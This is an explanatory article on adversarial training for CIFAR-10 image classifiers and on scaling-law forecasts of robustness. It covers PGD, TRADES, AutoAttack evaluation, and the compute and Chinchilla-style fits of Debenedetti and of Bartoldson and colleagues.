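# Scaling-law forecasts of the limit of adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10

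## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and how its progress is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give the right answer when someone alters its input to make it fail. Image classifiers are usually tested for it on CIFAR-10, a small dataset of labelled photographs, where the best models still classify only about 74 per cent of attacked images correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted curves to a large set of training runs and projected that accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90 per cent. They estimated that getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations (FLOPs), several hundred million times what their own largest run used.

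### The images and the attack

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each with one of ten labels: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Models are trained on 50,000 of them and tested on the other 10,000. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly when no attacker has altered them, at about 100 per cent.

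An adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it, although a person should still see the same thing in it. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. The standard CIFAR-10 rule lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, about 3 per cent of the range. Papers write this as a limit of 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures a change by its largest single component. The attacker cannot paint over a corner of the picture but can change all 3,072 values at once. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, a network with ordinary training correctly classifies 94.78 per cent of clean images and 0.0 per cent of attacked ones.

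The attacker also knows every parameter of the model. This assumption and the limit on changes make up the threat model. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, that researchers set such limits so that no allowed change should alter the true label. They also acknowledge that resisting such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general.

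Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can compute it exactly, because a single image has up to $17^{3072}$ allowed versions. Each of its 3,072 numbers can stay the same or move by up to 8 steps in either direction, which gives up to 17 settings per number. Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may make the model misclassify more images.

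### Training against the attack

The standard defence goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the problem as a minimum over a maximum. For a training set of $n$ images it reads:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} \; L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $f$ is the network, with parameters $\theta$. The attacker changes the image's pixel values by $\delta_i$, which must belong to $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes within the 8/255 limit. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. This is about 0.1 for a probability of 90 per cent and 2.3 for 10 per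 cent. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimization by finding parameters that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible on average over all the images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) gives an approximate answer to the inner problem. For a single image $x$ with label $y$, one update is

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y)\right)\right)$$

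The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, $\alpha$ sets how far to move, and the projection $\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}$ clips any change beyond the limit. For example, if a pixel value starts with a random change of +3, the step is 2, and the gradient stays positive, the change goes to +5, then +7, and then +8, because the projection clips +9 to the limit of 8.

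Adversarial training runs this attack afresh on each batch of images, then adjusts the parameters using the attacked versions. The approach makes sense only if PGD gets close to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. This is decent evidence but not proof, because PGD could still miss a rare point with much higher loss.

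Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1 per cent against a single gradient step, 50.0 per cent against seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent against twenty. They also found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing useful and gave every image the same class, while wider networks reached a lower loss under attack. Scaling laws quantify this effect of network size.

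Adversarial training as Bartoldson and colleagues do it, with ten PGD steps, takes about nine times as much compute per image as ordinary training. They measure compute in forward passes (one run of an image through the network). An ordinary training step takes about 3, and theirs takes 27: 20 for the attack, 1 for a reference pass on the clean image, and 6 for the loss and the parameter update.

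### The TRADES loss

Training only on attacked images tends to cost accuracy on clean ones. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. Some images the model gets wrong anyway. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the boundary between two classes that an allowed change pushes them across. Their TRADES loss has a term for each:

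$$L(f_\theta(x),\,y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta))$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images, regardless of the label. This second term is usually a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) explains. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

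Their tests on a small network show the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. A weight of 0.1 gave 91.31 per cent clean accuracy but only 26.53 per cent accuracy under a PGD attack. Raising the weight to 1 gave 87.01 and 44.68 per cent, and raising it to 5 gave 81.72 and 50.64 per cent.

Bartoldson and colleagues set the weight at 5. Their scaling laws predict the robust loss, which is the TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test images after an attack. This loss combines clean and attacked performance, so a value such as 0.6 can be interpreted only if the weight is known. Converting the robust loss into robust accuracy takes a further step.

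### Why the test has to be fixed

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was weak. One common cause is a network whose outputs are so extreme that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. PGD then stalls, even though small changes to the image would still fool the network.

AutoAttack is the field's answer to this. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks that need no tuning by the user:

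- A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and resumes from the best point so far.
- The same procedure with a different loss, built from ratios of differences between the network's raw class scores. Rescaling the scores leaves this loss unchanged, so extreme outputs cannot flatten it.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.
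- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Using a variety of attacks can change the result considerably. One network tested kept 79.67 per cent accuracy against the first attack but only 40.22 per cent against all four.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. All but one scored lower than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points and 8 by more than 30. The errors were large enough to reverse rankings. A 2019 model by Wang and Zhang had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9 per cent, about 20 points above the 47.04 reported for the model by Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, Wang and Zhang's model scored 26.93 and the older model scored 44.04.

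Fitting a scaling law requires measuring differences of a point or two between one model size and the next. If published figures overstate robust accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 40 points, depending on who ran which attack, they can't be used for this, because the curve would mostly reflect differences between the attacks.

RobustBench tests submitted models with AutoAttack and publishes the results; *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. Croce and colleagues exclude models that have zero gradients, contain random components, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. These features make gradient attacks harder but usually don't make the model much more robust. Each entry needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained network, though not necessarily with the public.

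AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness. RobustBench therefore has a second column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. One 2021 entry has an accuracy of 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack but 64.20 under an attack that its evaluators had prepared on a related model. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences. It has generally been reliable on models with plain adversarial training, which are the ones that matter for the forecast. On the leaderboard, the accuracy of these models under attack ranges from 44.04 per cent for Mądry and colleagues' model to 73.71 for the best model from Bartoldson and colleagues, with the original TRADES model at 53.08.

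The scaling-law runs use 40-step PGD, which takes less compute than AutoAttack and gives accuracies about one point higher. Since every run uses the same attack and much the same training recipe, the gap should have little effect on the shape of a fitted curve.

### Networks and synthetic images

Most of the leading entries are WideResNets. A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes very deep networks easier to train, and a WideResNet has more channels in each layer than the original design. WideResNet-28-10, for example, has a depth of 28 layers and a width factor of 10. Increasing the width adds parameters faster than increasing the depth, because the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width. At depth 82, raising the width factor from 4 to 16 increases the number of parameters from 20 million to 316 million. The 2024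 fits use only WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters.

Adversarial training also needs more data than the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. Since about 2021, the leading groups have added synthetic images. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produces as many new labelled images as the budget allows. This is usually a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 500 million samples, drawn mostly from 300 million different synthetic images.

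Researchers usually measure the quality of synthetic images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They pass a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through an existing image-recognition network, then compare the average features it extracts from each set and how those features vary together. A low FID means that the two sets have similar statistics, and zero means that the statistics match exactly. Bartoldson and colleagues got an FID of 35.54 from one generator with five steps per image, 6.79 with seven and 1.82 with twenty. Their best generator reached 1.65. FID describes whole sets, so it cannot show whether a particular image is good or correctly labelled. Even with an FID of zero, synthetic images could still differ from real ones in ways that matter for training.

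### The general form of a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs in order to predict the result of runs that nobody has made. The form behind the 90 per cent projection comes from work on language models by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$L$ is the predicted loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images seen. The other five numbers come from the fit. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unrelated to the PGD step size and the TRADES weight, which use the same letters. The first term is the loss due to limited model size, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second is the loss due to limited data, and it shrinks as $D$ grows. $E$, the irreducible loss, would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinitely many images.

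In an invented example, the first two terms start at 0.5 each, every doubling of $N$ or $D$ reduces the corresponding term by a fifth, and $E$ is 0.5. Compute grows roughly in proportion to $N$ times $D$, so doubling both requires about four times as much.

| Doublings of both N and D | Compute, relative to the start | First two terms together | Predicted loss | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
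| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.64 | 1.14 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.003 |

The first fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.20 and the twentieth lowers it by 0.003, and no amount of compute brings it below 0.5. Increasing only model size or only dataset size is worse. An infinitely large model trained on the original dataset would still have a loss of 1.0, because the data term would be unchanged.

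No training run shows $E$ directly, so researchers have to infer it from how quickly the curve flattens. This is hard because laws with different floors can give nearly the same values over several doublings. For example, a second invented law has a floor of 0.3 instead of 0.5, and its other terms start at a total of 1.2 and shrink by a sixth at each doubling. It gives 1.50, 1.30, 1.13 and 0.99 for the first four rows of the table, all within 0.02 of the original law.

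## Fitting robust accuracy directly to training compute

The simplest scaling law for robustness relates robust accuracy to compute alone, with no floor and no separate terms for model size and data. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) fitted such a law to CIFAR-10 models and found that accuracy barely rises with compute. Taken literally, their law means that raising robust accuracy from 60 to 71 per cent would require about 20 million times as much compute. But another group had already reached 70.69 per cent with about five times the compute of Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues' largest run.

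### The 320 training runs

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models, using more than ten thousand GPU hours. They varied six things:

- **Network:** four WideResNets (28-10, 34-10, 34-20 and 70-16), with 36 to 266 million parameters. One forward pass takes 10.5 billion operations in the smallest and 77.6 billion in the largest.
- **Activation function**, the nonlinear function applied inside the network: ReLU, or the smoother GELU.
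- **Loss:** cross-entropy on attacked images only, or the TRADES loss.
- **Attack during training:** 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 steps of PGD.
- **Schedule:** 100 epochs, or 400 epochs with weight averaging. An epoch here means 50,000 training images. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters over the course of training.
- **Data:** the CIFAR-10 photographs alone, or the photographs plus 1 million synthetic images.

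There are exactly 320 combinations of options, which suggests one run per combination. The combination that uses the most compute needs very roughly 170 times as much as the one that uses the least. The larger network accounts for a factor of 7.4, the longer schedule for 4, and the longer attack and the TRADES loss together for about 6.

They scored the finished models with AutoAttack. During training, they ran 40-step PGD on some of the test images and used the results to decide when to stop. This may make the scores slightly too high, since some of the same images were also used to select the model.

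### Predicting accuracy from the recipe

Before fitting robust accuracy to compute, Debenedetti and colleagues checked whether they could predict it from a model's training recipe. They used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. The inputs were the number of parameters, the number of PGD steps, and four binary choices: activation function, loss, weight averaging and synthetic data. They fitted 50 trees to 70 per cent of the runs, and the predictions for the other 30 per cent were close to the measured accuracies.

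Synthetic data, the loss and the number of parameters contributed most to the predictions. Accuracy varied a lot with the choice of loss and with weight averaging when training used no synthetic data. These choices mattered less, and model size mattered more, with synthetic data.

This is good evidence about the recipes in the grid, but it doesn't extend far beyond them. Every held-out recipe was a new combination of settings that were already in the trees' training data. Synthetic data was either absent or present, so the trees could not estimate the effect of 50 million images. Weight averaging always came with four times as many epochs, so its importance score also includes the effect of longer training.

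### The power law

For the compute fit, Debenedetti and colleagues divided the range of training compute into 19 equal bins and kept only the run with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each bin. To these best runs they fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\alpha}, \qquad C = 50.86,\quad \alpha = 0.01$$

The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.76, so it accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the best runs. The data span two orders of magnitude of compute, over which the fitted accuracy rises by a factor of $100^{0.01}$, or 1.047, for example from 57.3 to 60 per cent, which is less than 3 points. The fit uses only the best run in each bin, and a bin with many runs is more likely to contain a good recipe than a bin with few.

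The constant $C$ is the predicted accuracy at one unit of compute, but the unit is unclear. The paper defines FLOPs as operations per second in one place and uses them as a total for the training run in another. The largest run took about $5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, assuming 20 million images and the equivalent of about 35 forward passes for each. For that number, the formula gives 80 per cent, although no run scored above 60.14 per cent. Counting in trillions of operations gives 61 per cent, which is much more plausible, but the exponent is rounded, so the unit could also be billions.

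Ratios avoid the problem because the unit and the constant cancel. To go from accuracy $a_1$ to accuracy $a_2$, compute has to grow by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{a_2}{a_1}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ the power is 100. Going from 60 to 71 per cent, roughly the record at the time, takes $(71/60)^{100}$, or about $2 \times 10^{7}$ times the compute. A published value of 0.01 could stand for anything from 0.005 to 0.015, and this rounding alone changes the answer enormously:

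| Robust accuracy, starting from 60 per cent | Compute factor if α = 0.015 | Compute factor if α = 0.01 | Compute factor if α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 3 | 5 | 27 |
| 65 | 200 | 3,000 | 9 million |
| 71 | 7 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 90 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| 100 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10⁴⁴ |

The table leaves out the statistical uncertainty of the fit, for which Debenedetti and colleagues give no confidence interval.

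They also fitted carbon emissions to compute and got an exponent of 0.95, so ten times the compute produces about nine times the emissions. The same increase raises accuracy only from 60 to 61.4 per cent. Electricity costs also rise steeply with compute.

A power law with a positive exponent has no upper limit. In the last row of the table, $10^{25}$ times the compute raises robust accuracy from 60 per cent to an impossible 107 per cent. The law can describe the data over a limited range, but unlike Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 fit of the loss, it can't predict where accuracy will level off.

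The choice of formula strongly affects the forecast even well below 100 per cent accuracy. Suppose that the error rate, rather than the accuracy, follows a power law, and that this law also goes from 57.3 to 60 per cent accuracy over a hundredfold increase in compute. Halfway along that range (on a logarithmic scale), the two laws differ by about 0.04 points, far too little to distinguish with 19 noisy runs. But under the error law, reaching 71 per cent takes about $7 \times 10^{9}$ times the compute needed for 60 per cent, which is about 350 times as much as under the accuracy law.

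### Why more images changed the result

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, February 2023) reported 70.69 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack with a WideResNet-70-16, the largest network in the grid. The paper came out ten months before the compute fit. Its network trained for 2,000 epochs, compared with 400 in the grid, and so saw 100 million images instead of 20 million. The power law predicts that five times the compute would raise the grid's best result from 60.14 to about 61.1 per cent, but the paper's result was 10.6 points above the grid's best.

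Besides using more compute, Wang and colleagues trained on 50 million synthetic images instead of 1 million, and their images came from a better generator. FLOPs measure neither difference. For example, a training step uses the same number of FLOPs whether the image is new or the network has already seen it a dozen times.

How often the synthetic images repeat depends on the length of training and the number of images. Wang and colleagues also trained the same network for 400 epochs with 1 million synthetic images, which made up 70 per cent of each batch. The network saw each synthetic image about 14 times on average. In the 2,000-epoch run, synthetic images made up 80 per cent of each batch, but there were so many that the network saw each one only 1.6 times on average.

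In their results with the smaller WideResNet-28-10, longer training helped more when there were plenty of images. With 1 million synthetic images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 63.35 to 63.96 per cent, even though the batch size also doubled. With 20 million, the same increase in epochs raised it from 63.69 to 65.66 per cent. With no synthetic images, longer training lowered the best checkpoint's accuracy from 54.57 to 53.13 per cent. At 400 epochs, increasing the number of synthetic images from 1 million to 50 million added only 1.2 points.

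Debenedetti and colleagues had no runs that combined long training with tens of millions of images, so their fit could not capture the gain from doing both. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the compute-only law's predictions don't change with image quality. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that accuracy rose faster with compute in the runs with synthetic images than in those without, but their single curve for the best runs doesn't reflect this difference. They recommended more research on generating and using extra data.

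### The failed reproduction

The grid included a recipe from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, who had also released the synthetic images. The recipe trained a WideResNet-70-16 with 1 million synthetic images for 400 epochs, using the TRADES loss, ten attack steps and weight averaging. The published robust accuracy was 63.58 per cent. Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92 per cent, which is 3.66 points lower.

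Random variation between runs is very unlikely to explain the shortfall. Gowal and colleagues trained ten WideResNet-28-10 models without synthetic images and found a standard deviation of 0.39 points. Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.12 points over five runs with synthetic images. The shortfall is at least nine times either figure.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote their training code from scratch on top of a public library, compared it with released code and double-checked the settings, but the two papers still show some differences. Gowal and colleagues used SiLU, another smooth activation function, where the reproduction used GELU. They also generated the training attacks with the Adam optimizer, and they trained each model twice and kept the better one. Keeping the better model probably matters little, because their paired runs typically differed by only about 0.12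 points. It is unclear how much the other differences matter.

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the method may depend on brittle details of the training setup. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* provides independent support for this. It compared two well-known implementations of adversarial training that differed in the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the random start of the attack, and the mode of the network's normalization layers during the attack. Such differences could change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5 points.

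The published figure itself looks sound. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) reports 63.35 and 63.74 per cent for the same architecture with 1 million synthetic images and 400 epochs. Those models used a modified TRADES loss, so they don't reproduce the recipe exactly, but other researchers did reach this level with about the same training compute.

A shortfall of 3.66 points is serious for the power law because it is larger than the entire rise, of less than 3 points, used to fit the exponent. Under the law, going from 59.92 to 63.58 per cent would take about 375 times as much compute. Here the compute was about the same, so the difference must come from the details of training. If all 320 models fell short by the same proportion, $C$ would be too low but $\alpha$ would be right. If only the largest ones fell short, $\alpha$ would be too low as well.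 For example, if the curve rose from 57.3 to 63.58 per cent, the exponent would be about 0.023, and going from 60 to 71 per cent would take about 1,700 times as much compute instead of 20 million times.

Debenedetti and colleagues list the mismatch among their study's limitations, along with the lack of confidence intervals and the use of a single small, low-resolution dataset. They considered repeated runs and larger datasets impractical. One 400-epoch run of the largest network, with ten attack steps, took more than 16 days on a machine with four V100 GPUs.

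### Returns on compute with a fixed recipe

Other groups' results give a rough check on the exponent. For any two models trained in nearly the same way, the implied exponent is the logarithm of their accuracy ratio divided by the logarithm of their compute ratio.

| Source | What changed | Compute factor | Robust accuracy (per cent) | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Larger network, 1 million synthetic images | 7.4 | 63.35 to 65.54 | 0.017 |
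| Gowal and colleagues | Larger network, 1 million synthetic images | 7.4 | 60.73 to 63.58 | 0.023 |
| Wang and colleagues | 400 to 2,400 epochs, 20 million synthetic images | 6 | 63.69 to 67.31 | 0.031 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 400 to 2,000 epochs, and 1 million to 100 million synthetic images | 5 | 63.58 to 66.10 | 0.024 |
| Wang and colleagues | 400 to 2,000 epochs, and 1 million to 50 million synthetic images | 5 | 65.54 to 70.69 | 0.047 |

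Only the top three rows hold the set of synthetic images fixed, and each exponent comes from just two models. Still, all five exponents are above 0.015, the highest value that rounds to the published 0.01. With an exponent between 0.02 and 0.03, going from 60 to 71 per cent would take roughly 300 to 4,500 times the compute, which is thousands of times less than 20 million. The true figure may be higher, because gains shrink as training gets longer. In the 20-million-image runs by Wang and colleagues, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs added about 2 points, but doubling it from 1,200 to 2,400 added only 1.

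The weaker claim, that more compute alone adds little robust accuracy, still holds. Even with an exponent of 0.03, doubling the compute would raise robust accuracy from 60 to only 61.3 per cent. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites both this study and the 2024 loss fits as evidence that scale alone is not a full solution in computer vision. Most of the gain from 60 to 71 per cent came from changes to the training recipe, the largest of which was training for longer on many more synthetic images.

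## Fitting robust loss to model size and dataset size

A law with separate terms for model size and dataset size can account for the gain from training on more images, which a law based only on compute does not. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such a law to the robust loss, measured under 40-step PGD, of a large grid of models. They concluded that parameters and images should grow at about the same rate, and used this result to beat the earlier record with a model less than a third the size of the previous record holder.

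### The training runs

The grid contains eight WideResNets:

| WideResNet (depth-width) | 28-4 | 40-4 | 82-4 | 28-12 | 58-12 | 82-12 | 70-16 | 82-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 6 | 9 | 20 | 53 | 122 | 178 | 267 | 316 |

Bartoldson and colleagues generated training images with seven generator settings. For four settings, they produced 100 million images each and trained every network on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million. For the other three, they produced 30 million each and trained every network on 5, 10 and 30 million. This gives 232 combinations, and one more model trained on 300 million images makes 233. They report 238 runs and more than $10^{22}$ FLOPs for the whole study.

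Each run in the grid used images from a single generator setting, with no real photographs. The network saw almost every image only once, so $D$ is the number of images seen and very nearly the number of different images. Some images could repeat because batches did not divide evenly into 50,000, so a 5-million-image run might repeat about 120,000 images at the end. Jobs also stopped every 12 hours and resumed with a new random order, which could cause further repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues compared runs with and without such repeats and found no notable difference.

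The recipe is mostly the one Wang and colleagues used for the earlier record. Before the main runs, Bartoldson and colleagues searched for good batch sizes and learning rates at different dataset sizes. They chose a batch size of 1,024 images and a learning rate of 0.3 for up to 10 million images, and 2,048 and 0.2 for the larger datasets in the grid. The fit depends on this tuning because a learning rate that suited only the short runs would make extra data look less useful than it is.

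### Counting the operations

The study's cost rule is

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822 \times N \times D$$

The constant is the number of forward passes per training image multiplied by the number of operations per parameter in one pass.

The number of passes is 27, most of them for the attack. Each of the ten PGD steps takes only 2, one forward and one backward, because the attack needs the gradient for the image and not for the parameters. The reference pass on the clean image adds 1. The loss and the parameter update add 6: one forward pass on the clean image, one on the attacked image, and a full backward run for each image, which counts as 2 passes. Reusing the reference output in the loss would save one pass, but the study's code doesn't do this.

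One forward pass of a WideResNet-70-16 takes 77.6 billion operations, or 291 for each of its 267 million parameters. Multiplying 291 by 27 gives about 7,850, which is within half a per cent of the published constant. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) lists 38.8 billion operations for the same network, exactly half, apparently because it counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation.

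The same constant works for all eight networks because of how a WideResNet is built. *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) describes three groups of layers, all of which widen by the same factor. The image shrinks from 32 by 32 positions in the first group to 16 by 16 in the second and 8 by 8 in the third, while the number of channels doubles each time. A layer in one group therefore has four times as many parameters as a layer in the group before, but applies each of them at a quarter as many positions, so layers in all three groups need the same number of operations. One layer from each group, with parameters in the ratio 1 to 4 to 16, gives an average of $2 \times 3 \times 1024 / 21$, or about 293 operations per parameter. This average doesn't depend on depth or width. A count of 51.81 billion operations for WideResNet-82-12 in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) again gives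 291. Bartoldson and colleagues found that their rule was never off by more than 1 per cent.

For language models, the usual estimate of training compute is $6ND$, where $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). The constant here is about 1,300 times larger than 6. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of 9, and the rest comes from applying each parameter at many positions in the image.

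By this rule, the earlier record run, with 267 million parameters and 100 million images, took $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. The runs in the grid took between $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs.

### Reading the best split off the training curves

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the data in three ways. Approach 1 uses the training curves directly, for one generator at a time. At each of 1,000 levels of compute, they looked up which run had the lowest loss at that point and noted its $N$ and $D$. They removed any level at which a cheaper setting had already done better. They then fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes, which gives power laws:

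$$N^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{a}, \qquad D^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{b}$$

The stars mark the compute-optimal values. Since compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, the exponents $a$ and $b$ should add up to 1. For one of the better generators, the fitted values are $a = 0.56$ and $b = 0.43$, so with ten times the compute, the model should be 3.6 times as large and train on 2.7 times as many images.

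Approach 1 assumes no formula for the loss surface, but it is limited to the runs in the grid, which stops at 100 million images. According to the formula fitted in Approach 2, the best run at any budget above roughly $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs would need more images than that. So over the top tenfold range of compute, the best available run can improve only by having more parameters, which probably raises the estimate of $a$. Approach 1 also has no loss floor, so it can't be used to estimate a ceiling on robustness.

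### A formula with a floor

Approach 2 fits the three-term law that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used for a family of language models that included one named Chinchilla. With the published values it reads:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

For a network with 316 million parameters trained on 100 million images, the three terms are 0.06, 0.14 and 0.48. These values apply to synthetic images with an FID of zero. Real generators have a higher FID, so extra terms adjust $B$ and $E$. With the best generator, $B$ is about 7.5 instead of 9.89.

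Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the five numbers to 40 runs on images from their best generator. They minimised the difference between the logarithms of predicted and measured loss, using a penalty that limits the influence of outliers. They started the optimiser from 3,125 combinations of initial values and kept the best result.

They fitted the formula's five constants to only 28 of the 40 runs. They excluded the 12 runs in which a model with under 100 million parameters had trained on more than 10 million good images, because small models trained on large datasets had higher losses than the formula predicted.

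This choice is awkward because the dropped runs include some of the ones closest to compute-optimal. For each of the four smaller networks, the best dataset size under the fitted law is above 10 million images. The rule excludes a model of 53 million parameters trained on 30 million images, which is hardly overtrained by that standard. However, the exclusion doesn't seem to matter much. With the dropped runs included, the fit gives $A = 7.6$, $B = 9.70$, $E = 0.49$, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.23$.

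### Splitting a compute budget

For a fixed budget, $N$ times $D$ is fixed, so raising $N$ by 1 per cent means lowering $D$ by about 1 per cent. The first change lowers the loss by about $\alpha A/N^{\alpha}$ per cent of one unit, and the second raises it by $\beta B/D^{\beta}$ per cent. At the best split the two are equal:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Replacing $D$ with $\text{FLOPs}/(7822\,N)$ and solving for $N$ gives

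$$N^* = G\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{7822}\right)^{a}, \quad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{7822}\right)^{b}, \quad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

with $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ and $b = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The rounded parameters give $a = 0.49$ and $b = 0.51$. Bartoldson and colleagues report 0.48 and 0.52, presumably from unrounded ones.

At the earlier record's budget, with perfect images, $G$ is 0.48 and the best split is 52 million parameters and about 510 million images. With images from the best available generator, the best split is 93 million parameters and 287 million images. The table shows how the predicted loss above the floor changes with the split at the same budget, using the best generator.

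| Parameters | Images | Loss due to limited model size | Loss due to limited data | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 4.5 billion | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.203 |
| 79 million | 338 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.167 |
| 93 million | 287 million | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.167 |
| 178 million | 150 million | 0.070 | 0.099 | 0.169 |
| 267 million (earlier record) | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.172 |

The earlier record model was too large for its budget according to all three approaches. At that size, the budget allowed only 100 million training images, or about 0.4 per parameter, while the optimum under the scaling law is about 3. With that model and dataset size, 1 per cent more images would lower the loss about 1.6 times as much as 1 per cent more parameters.

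However, the loss changes very little near the best split, so the mistake wasted relatively little compute. The published parameters imply that the best split would reach the earlier record's loss with about 23 per cent less compute. The flatness also makes the best model size hard to estimate precisely. Rounding the two exponents to two digits can move the estimate anywhere between about 70 and 130 million parameters.

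Training a model smaller than the optimum can also make sense. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the model size and adding enough images to keep the same loss raises training compute by only about 10 per cent, while the smaller model uses half as much compute each time it classifies an image. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers of language models likewise train small models far past the compute-optimal point because these take little compute to run.

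### Comparison with language models

The exponents are close to the ones for language models:

| Study | Method | a (model size) | b (dataset size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Approach 1, one good generator | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Approach 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Approach 3, perfect images | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Best points on training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
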